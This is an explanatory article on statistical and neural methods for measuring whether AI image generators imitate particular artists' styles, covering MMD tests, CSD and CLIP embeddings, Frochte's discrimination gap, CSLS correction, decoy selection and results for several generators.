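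One of their measures was SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, position by position. It flagged a generated picture as too close to Edwin Dickinson's *An Anniversary* (1921), with a score of 0.657 against a threshold of 0.643. The painting is dark and muted, while the generated picture is brightly coloured and shows something different. They had only similarly dense brushwork in common. CLIP flagged no pairs. Because the rule accepts a 1% error rate, the researchers would have expected about 25 false alarms per generator, so one unrelated pair is unsurprising. It would still look alarming if presented by itself in court.

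Mukherjee and Chang propose comparing whole sets instead, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let the x's be the embeddings of one set, such as an artist's paintings, and the y's those of another, such as a generator's output:

MMD² = mean of k(x, x′) + mean of k(y, y′) − 2 × mean of k(x, y)

The function k measures the similarity of two works, and it is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The first term is the average similarity among the paintings, the second is the average among the generated pictures, and the third is based on the average between the two sets. If those averages are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.5. If both sets come from the same source, works from different sets are on average as similar as works from the same set, and the result is close to 0.

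To judge whether an MMD² value is larger than chance would produce, the test mixes all the works together, divides them at random into two new sets of the original sizes and recalculates MMD². It repeats this 500 times and counts how often a random division gives a value at least as large as the original. If this rarely happens, the two sets probably come from different sources. Between 6 and 10 pictures per set were usually enough to separate human from generated art.

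In an experiment on a single artist, they collected 200 of Monet's paintings of water lilies and had five image generators make 200 pictures each from the prompt "an oil painting of water lilies in the style of Claude Monet". The MMD² between two halves of Monet's own set was near 0. Every generator differed clearly from Monet, and most of the newer ones differed more. MMD² was 0.181 for Latent Diffusion (2021), 0.375 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022), 0.545 for FLUX (2024) and 0.501 for a version of FLUX that its developers had tuned for artistic images.

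These results don't show that the older generators imitated Monet better, because the test detects any difference between two sets of images, including differences in sharpness or variety. Two hundred images generated from a single prompt may be more alike than paintings that Monet made over many years, and this alone raises MMD² through its second term. Mukherjee and Chang note that later models tend towards photorealism, which would also raise MMD².

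The test is also designed to show that a generator's output is distinct, whereas an artist wants to show that it is close. Its false positive rate is the chance of declaring two sets different when they have the same source. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence of closeness, because a small sample can miss one, and a significant difference does not rule out imitation, because an imitator need not match the artist's whole output. To test for closeness, a researcher could calculate MMD² between the generated pictures and Monet's water lilies, then between the same pictures and other painters' ponds, and see which is smaller. Mukherjee and Chang did not make that comparison.

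They infer from their results that generators do more than repeat their training data. That is plausible for most of the output, but they accept that a generator could produce occasional copies without changing the statistic much, so they recommend a separate search for near-copies.

The measured difference between two sets of images also depends on the network used to compare them. Across ten art styles, the average MMD² between human works and Stable Diffusion's was 0.235 with CLIP, 0.145 with DreamSim (a network trained to match human judgements of similarity) and 0.047 with the component that Stable Diffusion uses to compress images. The difference was statistically significant every time.

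### What the training labels define as style

Researchers train a network to score similarity by giving it examples of pictures that count as similar, and these examples determine what the score measures. *Measuring Similarity between Artistic and AI Generated Images using Siamese Neural Networks* (Castro Elvira, Pineda Rugerio and colleagues, 2026) reports a network that was right in 99.4% of tests. In each test, it had to rate a painting as more similar to an AI reworking of that painting than to a randomly chosen picture. Some of the reworkings were radical. One prompt turned a picture of a cockatoo into a neon-lit city with a cybernetic bird. The network learned to recognise which painting a picture was made from, even when the style had changed completely, so its accuracy is almost no evidence that it can measure style imitation.

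CSD takes its labels from captions, so its artist tags define style as whatever pictures captioned with the same name have in common. The captions are often incomplete, and the tag list included "Van Gogh" and "Vincent Van Gogh" as separate styles. In *MegaStyle*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that even works Van Gogh painted in the same period can differ noticeably in style. They combined each of 170,000 written style descriptions with various subjects, generated pictures from them with Qwen-Image, and trained a network to treat pictures made from the same style description as similar.

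Gao and colleagues then tested the network on 2,400 styles it had not seen, again with pictures by Qwen-Image. Its first match was correct in 87.3% of cases, compared with 45.6% for CSD and 9.3% for CLIP. They recognise that using the same generator for training and testing may favour their network. On pictures that another generator, FLUX, made from the same descriptions, the network was right only 22.7% of the time, compared with 14.2% for CSD. On 275 real artworks in 40 styles, the network was right 85% of the time and CSD 70%.

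The network is probably better at telling whether two pictures look as if they came from the same instructions than whether they share an artist's style. An artist's style is looser, because it covers early and late works and different media. A network that separates two of Van Gogh's own ways of painting could give a low score to an imitation that most people would recognise as his style.

CSD's advantage over CLIP also depends on the collection. Jia and colleagues compiled WeART, a set of 280,000 artworks that shares only 3% of its artists with WikiArt and has more Chinese painting, digital art and children's illustration. CLIP did better than CSD on WeART, and the gap was much wider for Chinese art and children's illustration than for the collection as a whole.

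| Share of queries with a correct first match | CLIP | CSD |
|---|---|---|
| WikiArt (Somepalli and colleagues) | 59.4% | 64.6% |
| WeART (Jia and colleagues) | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| Chinese art in WeART (Jia and colleagues) | 52.5% | 37.8% |
| Pictures by Qwen-Image (Gao and colleagues) | 9.3% | 45.6% |

An illustrator or a Chinese ink painter therefore cannot rely on CSD's results for European oil painting. Someone would first have to test CSD on works like theirs.

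Researchers can also use people's judgements as labels. Deng, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer*, collected 34,608 votes on which of two repainted photographs better captured the style of a reference painting, better preserved the photograph and worked better overall. They measured agreement between voters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa for style was 0.547 when both pictures were made from the same photograph and painting, and 0.389 when the photographs and paintings differed. A network trained on the votes matched people's rankings much better than Gram matrices did. However, each style came from one painting, so voters judged the look of a single work and not what recurs across an artist's career.

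*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) reports that people are more consistent when they compare pictures than when they give each pair a number. Its participants pick the odd one out of three images, judging a single aspect such as lighting. Automatic graders that give numbers can also use a different scale for each style. One grader in *StyleJudge* gave Pop Art an average of 2.7 out of 10 and watercolour 7.8, while people's averages for the different styles all lay between 4.8 and 6.4. A 6 from that grader would therefore be unusually high for a Pop Art imitation but unusually low for a watercolour.

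### Why subject matter keeps coming back

None of these labels fully separates style from subject. If a painter mostly painted Paris streets, a network that learns from the painter's name can succeed by recognising Paris streets. Gao and colleagues found that CSD still relies on subject matter to find matches, and they blame its labels. Somepalli and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 simply for a painting in an artist's style, CSD's first match was by that artist in 24.5% of cases. When they asked for a dog in the artist's style, the figure was 4.9%. Part of the drop may be because the generator imitated the style less faithfully when painting dogs.

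A network can also give high scores to copying. When Gao and colleagues used their own network to score eight methods of style transfer, the highest score, 85.6, went to a method that tended to copy the reference picture, including its content. Their own method scored 76.2, but people chose it as the best match in style more than twice as often as the copying method.

Jia and colleagues try to subtract the subject. They treat DINOv2's embedding as a description of content, after further training to make it comparable with CLIP's, and add written descriptions of each picture's style and content by GPT-4o. This gives a style vector s and a content vector c. They then remove from s most of the part that points in the direction of c:

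s′ = s − α × (s · c / |c|²) × c

If s is (3, 4), c is (1, 0) and α is 1, the result is (0, 4), which has no component in the direction of c. In practice, α is smaller when s and c are more alike, because some of the link between style and content is real, and the result is rescaled to length 1. With this method, the first match was correct in 70.3% of cases on WeART, compared with 66.8% for CLIP, and in 63.9% of cases for Chinese art, compared with 52.5%.

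The method treats DINOv2 as describing only content. This cannot be quite right, because DINOv2 found the correct artist on WikiArt 40% of the time. Some of that success may come from style, and subtracting it would remove part of what the score is supposed to measure.

For some artists, it isn't clear that a style score should exclude subject matter. People recognise Thomas Kinkade's paintings partly by their cottages, streams and gardens, which recur throughout his work, as his colours do. A score that excluded these subjects would measure how he painted. Including them would bring the score closer to what his buyers recognise, but would also raise it for any other painter's cottages.

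## Checking that an artist can be told apart from others

Before scoring a generated picture, a researcher has to check that the score distinguishes the artist's real work from other artists' work. Isaac Levitan and Ivan Shishkin, for example, both painted Russian forests and fields in the nineteenth century. If Levitan's paintings score as more similar to Shishkin's than to one another, a high score for a generated birch forest doesn't show which of the two the model imitated. The check needs only authentic works, so a researcher can finish it before generating any pictures.

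### ArtSavant's test on real works

Moayeri and colleagues argue that if software can consistently pick out an artist's works from those of hundreds of others, the artist must have a style of their own. They trained ArtSavant's classifier on 80% of their reference collection, which contains about 91,000 WikiArt works by 372 artists. It named the right artist for 72.8% of the pictures held back from training, judging each one separately.

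ArtSavant then takes a majority vote over all of an artist's held-back works, of which there are at least 20. It reports a match only if at least half of the works are classified as the same artist's, and otherwise gives no answer. For example, 12 votes out of 20 for Canaletto would produce a match, but 9 would not, even if the other 11 were scattered among other painters. With this rule, ArtSavant recognised 89.3% of the artists.

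Voting over an artist's pictures corrects occasional mistakes but not consistent ones. If every picture had the same 72.8% chance of being classified correctly, fewer than one artist in a hundred would fail a vote over 20 pictures. About one in ten failed, so the mistakes must be concentrated on particular artists. Many of them worked in a genre with strong conventions, such as portraits or Renaissance narrative scenes. Palma il Giovane's pictures differ only slightly from those of other Italian painters of his time, and Jamie Wyeth's look much like those of his father, Andrew. Most of the artists who failed got just under half the votes.

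Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether the classifier would credit an artist with the works of a similar artist missing from the collection. For each artist tested, they removed the artist whose works the classifier most often mistook for the first artist's, retrained it on the remaining 371 artists, and gave it the removed artist's works. The vote credited these works to the first artist in only three cases. This is some evidence that a painter who merely works in a similar manner to someone else won't be mistaken for them. But the collection usually still included other similar artists, who could have drawn votes away from the first. Moayeri and colleagues warn that if the collection has only one artist in a given style, the software will overestimate how unusual that artist is, so they recommend adding more artists with very similar styles.

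The classifier also did better than general-purpose scores. Given one picture, it ranked others by the same artist above the rest with an average AUC of 0.979, compared with 0.891 for CSD and 0.861 for CLIP. Its advantage was that it had been trained on other works by the same 372 artists. Researchers who use CSD or CLIP without such training need to check separately that the score works for the artist in question.

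### The discrimination gap

Jörg Frochte, a computer scientist in Bochum, proposed one in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*. His discrimination gap compares two numbers for each artist. The first is the median similarity over all pairs of the artist's own works, called the within value, w. To get the second, a researcher takes every other artist in turn and finds the median similarity over all pairs that join a work by the first artist to one by the other. The highest of these medians is the cross value, c, and the artist who produced it is the closest competitor. The gap is the difference:

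g = w − c

Levitan's 20 works in Frochte's collection make 190 pairs, with a median CSD similarity of 0.289. The median between his works and Shishkin's is 0.319, higher than with any other artist's works. Levitan's gap is therefore 0.289 − 0.319 = −0.030, so by CSD his paintings are typically more similar to Shishkin's than to one another.

A museum visitor could still tell Levitan from Shishkin. Both painted birch and pine woods, low horizons and deep views, but Levitan's colour is softer and his brushwork looser, while Shishkin painted trees in precise botanical detail. A negative gap means only that this score cannot separate the two painters, not that Levitan has no style.

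Frochte's collection contains 1,645 public-domain works by 89 artists, with 10 to 27 works each. Twenty artists failed, with a negative gap, and 18 passed narrowly, with gaps between 0 and 0.05. Frochte also calculated how often a random pair of an artist's own works scores higher than a random pair of one work by the artist and one by the closest competitor. The average was 47% for the artists who failed, which is about chance, and 69% for those who passed, so about three in ten comparisons went the wrong way even for them.

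He also scored individual authentic works against all 89 pools, leaving each work out of its own artist's pool. For four artists with clearly positive gaps, the correct pool ranked first for 23 of 24 works. For Levitan and three others with negative gaps, it ranked first for 2 of 24. If Levitan's pool does not rank first for most of his own works, it would not rank first for a perfect imitation either.

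The similarities among each artist's own works also show why one cut-off cannot serve every artist. Goya's works in the collection have a median similarity of 0.745 to one another, so a similarity of 0.5 to them would be unusually low. A new picture with a similarity of 0.5 to Levitan's works would be closer to them than they usually are to each other.

Results for single artists are less certain than the overall rate. Levitan's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.079 to 0.012, so his true gap might be slightly positive, and only 3 of the 20 negative gaps have intervals entirely below zero. The number of artists who fail also depends on the statistic, falling to 14 with the mean in place of the median and rising to 31 with the lower quartile. Levitan's gap stayed negative in most random splits of a stricter test, in which Frochte chose the closest competitor using some of the works and measured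 the gap on the rest.

### How the comparison group changes the result

Adding artists to a collection can lower a gap but never raise it, because the cross value is the highest median among all competitors. On average, 4.7% of artists had a negative gap in a set of 32 drawn from WikiArt, compared with 14.8% in the full set of 128. In ArtBench-10, a larger collection of paintings and prints, the rate rose from 11.3% with 89 artists to 39.4% with all 1,639. An expert can therefore make almost any artist look distinctive by leaving out the closest competitors. For six of the 15 artists with the most negative gaps, removing the single closest competitor turned the gap positive. This was not enough for Levitan, because a second painter's works are also closer to his than his own are to each other.

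Artists are also easier to tell apart when their styles differ widely, as with an Impressionist, a Cubist and a ukiyo-e printmaker. When Frochte drew 128 artists from a single style category of ArtBench-10, 25.9% failed the check, compared with 13.6% when he spread the same number over ten categories.

Small pools produce more failures, because a median over few pairs is unreliable and the highest of many unreliable medians tends to be too high. The table shows the share of artists with a negative gap when Frochte varied the number of works and kept the number of artists at 89.

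| Works per artist | Frochte's collection | WikiArt | ArtBench-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.4% | 27.5% | 19.4% |
| 19 | – | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| 24 | – | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| All available | 22.5% | 11.9% | 11.1% |

More works help, but even with every available work about one artist in nine fails in the two large collections.

Painters are harder to tell apart in some movements than in others. Ashton (2026), in *Style or Signature?*, took ten paintings by each of 32 twentieth-century and Impressionist painters, eight from each of four movements, and guessed who painted each one from the five most similar pictures, as measured by CLIP. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The method was right for 24% of Cubist paintings, 40% of Impressionist ones, 51% of Surrealist ones and 71% of Abstract Expressionist ones. Art historians also find some Cubist pictures by Picasso and Braque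 hard to tell apart. All the painters had the same number of works, so pool size does not explain the differences. Subject matter may explain part of them, because the study did not match it across movements.

Technique can distort the gap in either direction. CSD gives two works by the same artist an average similarity of 0.496 if they share a technique and 0.366 if they don't, as with a painting and a watercolour. Gustave Doré's pool mixes paintings, drawings and prints, which lowers his within value, and his gap is −0.066 with Goya as the closest competitor. Among 67 artists with at least ten paintings, 15 failed when Frochte used all their works and 9 when he used only their paintings. Mixed pools cut to the same sizes as the painting pools still failed more often, so most of the improvement came from technique rather than pool size.

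Goya has the opposite problem, as he may pass largely because etchings look unlike oil paintings. His pool consists entirely of etchings, and his gap of 0.255 is well above zero. Apart from the Japanese printmakers, however, only two other artists in the collection, Piranesi and José Guadalupe Posada, are represented mainly by prints. Testing whether CSD can identify Goya's own style would require comparing his etchings with etchings by many other artists.

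When Frochte matched subjects by using only portraits from WikiArt, the number of failures among 99 artists rose from 10 to 17. Subject is part of what distinguishes one painter from another, so he recommends matching technique but leaving subjects mixed. But the portrait test is more relevant if a dispute concerns only how someone paints, so a researcher can run both tests and report both.

### Correcting for crowded regions

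Some negative gaps arise because embeddings are unevenly spread. If an artist's works form a tight cluster, they can have fairly high similarity to many works by other people. Goya's etchings are the closest competitor for seven of the 89 artists, including Doré and Delacroix. With an even spread, each artist would be the closest competitor for about one other.

*Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, a study of how to match words between languages, met a related problem. Some word embeddings were the nearest neighbour of far too many others. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) therefore introduced cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which lowers the score of anything in a crowded region. Frochte adapted it to compare a picture x with an artist's pool A:

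CSLS(x, A) = 2 × s(x, A) − r(x) − mean of r(a)

Here s(x, A) is the average similarity between the picture and the works in the pool. r(x) is the picture's average similarity to its 15 nearest neighbours in the whole collection, so it is high when the picture lies in a crowded region. The last term is the average of this same quantity over the works in the pool.

Suppose a picture has an average similarity of 0.50 to one artist's pool and 0.48 to another's, and its own r is 0.55. The first artist scores higher on plain similarity. But if the first artist's works have an average r of 0.70 and the second's only 0.50, the CSLS scores are 1.00 − 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.25 and 0.96 − 0.55 − 0.50 = −0.09. The second artist now scores higher, because the first artist's works are close to many pictures and this one is not unusually close to them.

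To measure the effect, Frochte first replaced the similarity of single pairs with the average similarity to a pool, which reduces the influence of unusual pairs. This reduced the failures in his collection from 20 to 12, and CSLS reduced them further to 4. The number fell from 10 to 3 out of 128 on WikiArt, and from 479 to 298 out of 1,639 on ArtBench-10.

CSLS also adjusts for how varied each artist's output is, because a work's nearest neighbours often include other works by the same artist. This accounts for roughly half of the improvement in Frochte's collection. When he excluded the artist's own works from the neighbours, 9 artists still failed. He kept those works in because excluding them requires knowing who made the picture, which is usually what the score is meant to help find out.

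CSLS scores also depend on the collection, so two experts with different collections would get different scores for the same picture and couldn't compare them. Levitan's gap rises from −0.029 to only 0.001 on the corrected scale, and Shishkin remains his closest competitor. Frochte advises treating such a result as a failure. Changing the network doesn't remove the problem either. With CSLS, 4 artists still fail on CSD, 2 on CLIP, 2 on SigLIP and 18 on DINOv2, and the remaining competitors are mostly neighbours in art history.

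### Random pairs and closest competitors

An expert's accuracy figure can also depend heavily on which wrong answers the test included. Frochte showed this with a verification test. He repeatedly set aside 17 of his 89 artists, paired their works so that half the pairs were by the same artist and half by different artists, and measured how well CSD similarity separated the two groups. When he drew the different-artist pairs at random, the AUC was 0.891. Most of those pairs were easy to tell apart because two random artists in the collection usually differ greatly in period and style.

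The AUC fell to 0.709 when each artist's works were paired with those of the closest competitor among the other 16. This means that in about three comparisons out of ten, a pair by two different artists scored higher than a pair by the same artist. CSLS raised the earlier AUC only to 0.905 and this one to 0.737. A simple classifier trained on labelled pairs by other artists, and using larger images, reached 0.922 and 0.755, so training helped but most of the drop remained.

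Even 0.709 may be too high for a crowded field, because Frochte found each closest competitor among only 16 candidates. On ArtBench-10, the AUC was 0.590 when he searched 326 candidates and 0.730 when he limited the search to 16. Hundreds of illustrators may work in the same genre as a claimant, so an expert who reports 0.89 for "telling artists apart" would overstate how well the score separates the claimant from similar artists. Reporting the AUC for the closest competitor, with the number of candidates searched, would be less misleading.

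### Building a reference pool and choosing decoys

Files labelled with an artist's name may not show that artist's own work, so they need to be checked. Frochte began with 2,736 files for 113 artists from Wikimedia Commons and rejected 463 because they showed imitations or unrelated subjects. Further checks removed book covers, photographs of framed pictures on museum walls and second copies of the same work. Raphael's pool still contained four copies by others and one work by his school, and without these five his gap with Andrea Mantegna was no longer negative.

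In *Art Authentication with Vision Transformers*, Schaerf, Popovici and Postma (2023) started from Van Gogh's catalogue raisonné and removed paintings whose authenticity experts now question. Their first comparison set had 69 copies, forgeries and other imitations, along with 600 paintings by artists who used related techniques, such as Cézanne and Toulouse-Lautrec. From the results, they concluded that many of these artists were too unlike Van Gogh, so they built a second set of 137 paintings, all imitations.

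That choice suits authentication but not a test of style imitation, which should give a skilled imitation a high score. The decoys should be artists who worked independently in a similar style, and they should be closer to Van Gogh than most of the 600 were. They should include a follower with an independent career, because a score that can't separate the follower from Van Gogh can't show which of the two a generator imitated. Forgeries and copies belong in neither the Van Gogh group nor the decoy group.

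The following procedure combines these points with Frochte's recommendations:

1. Choose one technique and collect the artist's authentic works in it, with varied subjects. An artist who works in both oil and watercolour needs two pools and two scores.
2. Check who made each work, using a catalogue or the artist's own records. Remove copies, workshop pieces and duplicates, crop frames and margins, and convert all images to the same size and format.
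3. Collect well over ten works per artist if they exist. With ten, about a fifth to a quarter of artists fail.
4. Choose the decoys before calculating any scores. Include several artists who share the technique and tradition, with similar numbers of works. As with the impostors method for texts, distant decoys make the test too easy. In a dispute, the other side could be asked to name some of them.
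5. Calculate the gap with the same network, image size and formula that will later score the generated pictures. Report it with its confidence interval, the closest competitor, and the numbers of artists and works.
6. If the gap is negative or close to zero, try CSLS on a fixed and published collection and calculate the gap again.
7. If it is still negative or close to zero, do not use the score as evidence about that artist. It may still show that a picture belongs to a tradition, such as Russian landscape painting. People who compare the picture with reference works may be able to say more.

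An artist can pass every step and still be hard to tell apart from another artist who is not in the collection. Frochte calls a positive gap necessary but not sufficient for trusting the score.

### Living illustrators

The artists most likely to complain about image generators are the least covered in this research. Frochte tried to include contemporary digital illustrators, but their works are under copyright and not on Wikimedia Commons. ArtSavant's collection includes only artists with at least 100 works on WikiArt. If Greg Rutkowski were added to it, he might be recognisable simply because no one else in it paints dragons for card games.

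Other researchers have collected illustrators' work. *Anime Style Space Exploration Using Metric Learning and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) used about 417,000 portraits by 2,513 artists from Danbooru, an anime image board. It identified the artists by the site's tags and excluded those with fewer than 50 works. *From Imitation to Innovation* (2025) combined 567 WikiArt artists with 672 film and game illustrators, 593 children's book artists, 781 contemporary artists and 172 Chinese painters, each with at least 30 works. It grouped similar works and kept the groups in which one artist had made more than half.

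*From Imitation to Innovation* reports 2,785 artists with distinct personal styles, which is the total size of its five groups. Either every artist tested had a distinct style or the group sizes already leave out those who didn't, so the figures give no failure rate for illustrators. Requiring at least 30 or 50 works per artist also excludes many people early in their careers.

Some studies avoid the difficulty by choosing artists who are easy to recognise. *StyleProtect* (2025), which tests a way of protecting artists from imitation, used ChatGPT to suggest artists with distinct styles, checked the suggestions by hand and kept 30 artists, with three to five works each. That may be reasonable for testing a protection tool, but success with these 30 is weak evidence of success with an illustrator whose work resembles that of a dozen colleagues. Three to five works is also a small pool, and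 Frochte could not measure pools of fewer than ten.

*Handcrafted Feature-Assisted One-Class Learning for Artist Authentication in Historical Drawings* (Ugail, Ritch-Frel and Matuzava, 2026) illustrates how little a small pool can prove. It describes software for artists with few surviving drawings. The software represents each drawing by five numbers, including measures of its contrast and the complexity of its lines. For each of ten artists, the researchers trained a small network on 20 drawings to compress and rebuild these numbers. If the network rebuilt a new drawing's numbers badly, the software rejected the drawing as someone else's.

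Each artist's network was tested on nine more drawings by that artist and 81 by the other nine artists. Overall, the networks wrongly accepted 9.5% of drawings by other artists, but the rate ranged from 0% for the American portraitist Thomas Sully to 23.5% for the Italian painter Guercino, whose network accepted several drawings by Michelangelo and Raphael. The average would therefore have misled a court about the error rate for either Sully or Guercino.

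The rates for genuine drawings are even less certain. The software accepted six of nine by John Constable, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 88%. It accepted all nine by Sully, but the lower bound of the interval is still only 70%. An illustrator who can hold back only nine pictures for testing would get similarly wide intervals, however good the software is.

Unlike Levitan, living illustrators can supply dated original files, say which pictures they drew to a client's house style, and name the colleagues whose work people confuse with theirs. A Reddit user found Hollie Mengert's 32 illustrations enough for fine-tuning, and those illustrations would make a larger pool than any in Frochte's collection. The decoys would be harder to get, since other illustrators in the animation industry would have to agree to lend their work.

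## Testing what an image model produces

Once a score reliably separates an artist's real work from that of artists with similar styles, a researcher can apply it to generated pictures. How often a model appears to imitate the artist depends on the prompts, the other artists in the comparison, and the definition of success. In published results, the share of pictures attributed to the artist ranges from almost none to 81%.

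### The procedure

A researcher who generates a thousand pictures and shows a court the best ten can make almost any model look like a skilled imitator. To prevent this, the researcher should settle the following procedure before seeing any pictures:

1. Record the model, its version and settings, the exact prompts and the number of pictures per prompt.
2. Choose a fixed list of subjects, some typical of the artist and some not, and use all of them in every condition.
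3. Give the model each subject with the artist's name, without any name, and with the name of each decoy artist. If the software allows it, start from the same random noise each time, so that only the name changes.
4. Start a new session for every picture.
5. Keep every picture, and count refusals and failed attempts.
6. Search for near-copies of existing works and report them separately.
7. Score the remaining pictures against the artist's reference pool and all the decoys' pools, using the same network and formula as in the check on authentic works.
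8. Report how often the artist's pool ranks first in each condition.

Fixing the subject of the prompt matters because an artist's name alone can lead the model to reproduce famous works. When Somepalli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a painting in Warhol's style without naming a subject, it always returned a version of his *Marilyn Diptych*, and Klimt's name always produced *The Kiss*. Such pictures would score high for style, but they are closer to copies of particular works than to imitations of a style. The model did not always keep to a subject when given one. A prompt for a woman in the style of Thomas Kinkade still produced his usual scenery.

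Testing each artist in a new session keeps one artist's work out of another's test. *The Art That Poses Back* reports that ChatGPT, after making pastiches of several artists' works, put a version of Ion Grigorescu's painting *Măriuca* into a pastiche of a work by Philip Patkowitsch.

The pictures made without a name show how often the score matches the artist by default. Suppose someone tests for Greg Rutkowski's style with 20 subjects and five pictures of each. If his pool ranks first for 70 of the 100 pictures with his name and 65 of those without it, the score is mostly detecting fantasy painting in general. If it ranks first for only 5 of the pictures without his name, the name clearly changed the output. A high count without the name means that this test cannot separate his influence from the conventions of the genre. The model may still be imitating him, because it may have learned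 his style well enough to use it for any fantasy subject.

Those 100 pictures show only 20 subjects, so they are not 100 independent tests. In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Adobe handled the same problem by recalculating their accuracy 2,000 times, each time with a new random sample of artist names, prompts and starting noise.

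### Early estimates

Casper and colleagues chose 70 living digital artists who each had more than 100 images in LAION, the collection of captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion. They prompted version 1.5 for artwork from each artist, then used CLIP to pick the best label for each picture from the 70 artists and three general labels, such as "Digital Artwork". Over ten rounds, CLIP picked the right artist 81.0% of the time, compared with 1.4% for random guessing. For the 250 artists with the most images in the collection, the rate was 81.2%.

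The researchers also ran the test with 70 randomly generated names, and CLIP matched six of them (8.6%). Barring a coincidence, none of these names belonged to an artist, so CLIP can sometimes link a picture to a name for reasons unrelated to any artist's work.

The 81.0% is hard to interpret because CLIP is used both to generate the images and to identify the artist. Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives its prompts through CLIP's text network. If CLIP wrongly associated an artist's name with purple portraits, the generator might produce purple portraits and CLIP would match them to that name, even if the artist had never painted one. Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP, used in this way, is poor at naming the artists of real works but good at naming those of generated ones. They suggest this may be because developers often tune generators with CLIP.

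A second experiment by Casper and colleagues avoids the problem by using real pictures. For each artist, they took the top result of a Google image search and compared it with ten imitations of that artist and 690 imitations of the others. For 63 of the 70 artists, the real picture was significantly closer to the imitations of its own artist. But when they assigned the real pictures to artists at random, an average of 16 of 70 comparisons were still significant, which should almost never happen with a sound test that strict. This is probably because ten pictures from the same prompt resemble one another, so a real picture that happens to be close to one will be close to all ten, and the test counts this as ten separate pieces of evidence. The difference between 63 and 16 still suggests real imitation, though one picture per artist is little evidence of what recurs across a body of work.

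Somepalli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a painting in the style of each of 96 artists, most of them from WikiArt, and measured its similarity to the average CSD embedding of that artist's works. Leonid Afremov and Georges Seurat scored high, while Ruan Jia and Rutkowski scored low. Artists who scored high with this open prompt also tended to score high when the prompt asked for a woman in their style.

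Somepalli and colleagues chose their cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8 by looking through these results. They presented the cut-offs as a hypothesis and did not test them on authentic works. Scores also shift with the wording of the prompt. In *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, Frochte generated pictures with models he had fine-tuned on two Japanese artists, Tōshūsai Sharaku and Kawanabe Kyōsai. Adding the words "late-Edo Japanese ukiyo-e" to the prompt raised the average similarity to Sharaku's works from 0.308 to 0.503, and to Kyōsai's from 0.225 to 0.370. The added words did not change which artist's works the pictures were closer to. Comparing an artist with decoys is therefore less sensitive to prompt wording than an absolute score is.

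Moayeri and colleagues compared artists with one another. They prompted three models, Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney, with the titles of paintings followed by the artist's name. ArtSavant's classifier then assigned each picture to one of its 372 artists. The researchers considered an artist at risk if the classifier assigned at least half of the pictures made in that artist's name to that artist. On average across the three models, 20.2% of artists met this threshold, compared with 89.3% when the classifier judged real works.

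The results varied widely between artists. For about a quarter of the artists, the classifier recognised fewer than 5% of the generated pictures. For 16 artists it recognised more than 75%. These included Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, but also the living painter Jacek Yerka.

Titles tend to name subjects that the artist painted, which may help the classifier. When the researchers instead used 120 prompts that combined an object and a place, such as a bottle in a forest, the share of artists at risk fell from 20% to 8%. Somepalli and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked for a dog. CSD's nearest real match was by the right artist more often when they asked for a woman (10.8% of cases) or a house (6.4%) than for a dog, but still far less often than when the prompt set no subject. With dog prompts, the match rate tended to fall less for painters of varied subjects. A test with only unusual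 subjects can therefore understate imitation of a specialist, such as Antoine Blanchard, who painted Paris streets.

ArtSavant also compares generated pictures with the work of similar human artists. Moayeri and colleagues had already tested whether the classifier would credit an artist with the real works of a similar one. Whenever they flagged a set of generated pictures as style copying, those pictures had won a larger share of the votes for the copied artist than the similar artist's real works had. The generated pictures were therefore more like the copied artist's work than the similar artist's were.

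The 81% and 20% figures can both be right because the studies measured different things. Casper and colleagues tested which artist's name CLIP associates with a picture, while Moayeri and colleagues tested whose real works it looks like, with five times as many artists to choose from. The 20% may still be too low. A classifier trained only on real paintings can miss an imitation because generated images differ from scans in ways other than style, and versions of the classifier with more layers did worse on generated pictures. All three generators are also several years old.

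### Four newer models

Frochte tested Seedream 5.5, FLUX 3, Kling 3 Omni and Nano Banana 2. He chose four artists with a clearly positive discrimination gap, meaning that CSD rates their works as more similar to each other than to anyone else's, and four with a negative one. He selected six works by each artist at random and wrote a prompt for each work with the artist's name, the technique and a description of the scene. Of the 192 expected pictures, he left out five because a model refused the request or the picture showed a frame. He scored each remaining picture against the pools of all 89 artists in his collection, after removing the original work from its artist's pool.

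| Artist | Gap | Real works for which the artist's pool ranked first | Generated pictures for which it ranked first | Median rank of the artist's pool for generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimshaw | 0.268 | 6 of 6 | 20 of 24 | 1 |
| Goya | 0.255 | 6 of 6 | 23 of 23 | 1 |
| Hals | 0.200 | 5 of 6 | 21 of 24 | 1 |
| Sharaku | 0.193 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 | 1 |
| Zurbarán | −0.008 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 23 | 4 |
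| Levitan | −0.030 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 24 | 3.5 |
| Doré | −0.066 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 | 18 |
| Kyōsai | −0.085 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 21 | 5 |

In total, the intended artist ranked first for 88 of 95 pictures when the gap was positive and for 1 of 92 when it was negative. The score also fails to match Levitan's own paintings to him, so his result doesn't show how well the models imitate him.

The mistakes were predictable. Of the 24 pictures made for Levitan, 19 were closest to the works of Ivan Shishkin, the competitor that Frochte's check on authentic works had already identified. Similarly, 12 of 23 pictures for Zurbarán were closest to the works of Georges de La Tour, and 15 of 21 for Kyōsai were closest to those of Sharaku. All three competitors belonged to the same tradition as the intended artist.

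The results for Gustave Doré varied with the technique of the original work. Frochte selected six of his works: three oil paintings, two wood engravings and an ink drawing. Every prompt named Doré, but his pool had a median rank of 4.5 for pictures based on the works on paper and 27.5 for those based on the paintings.

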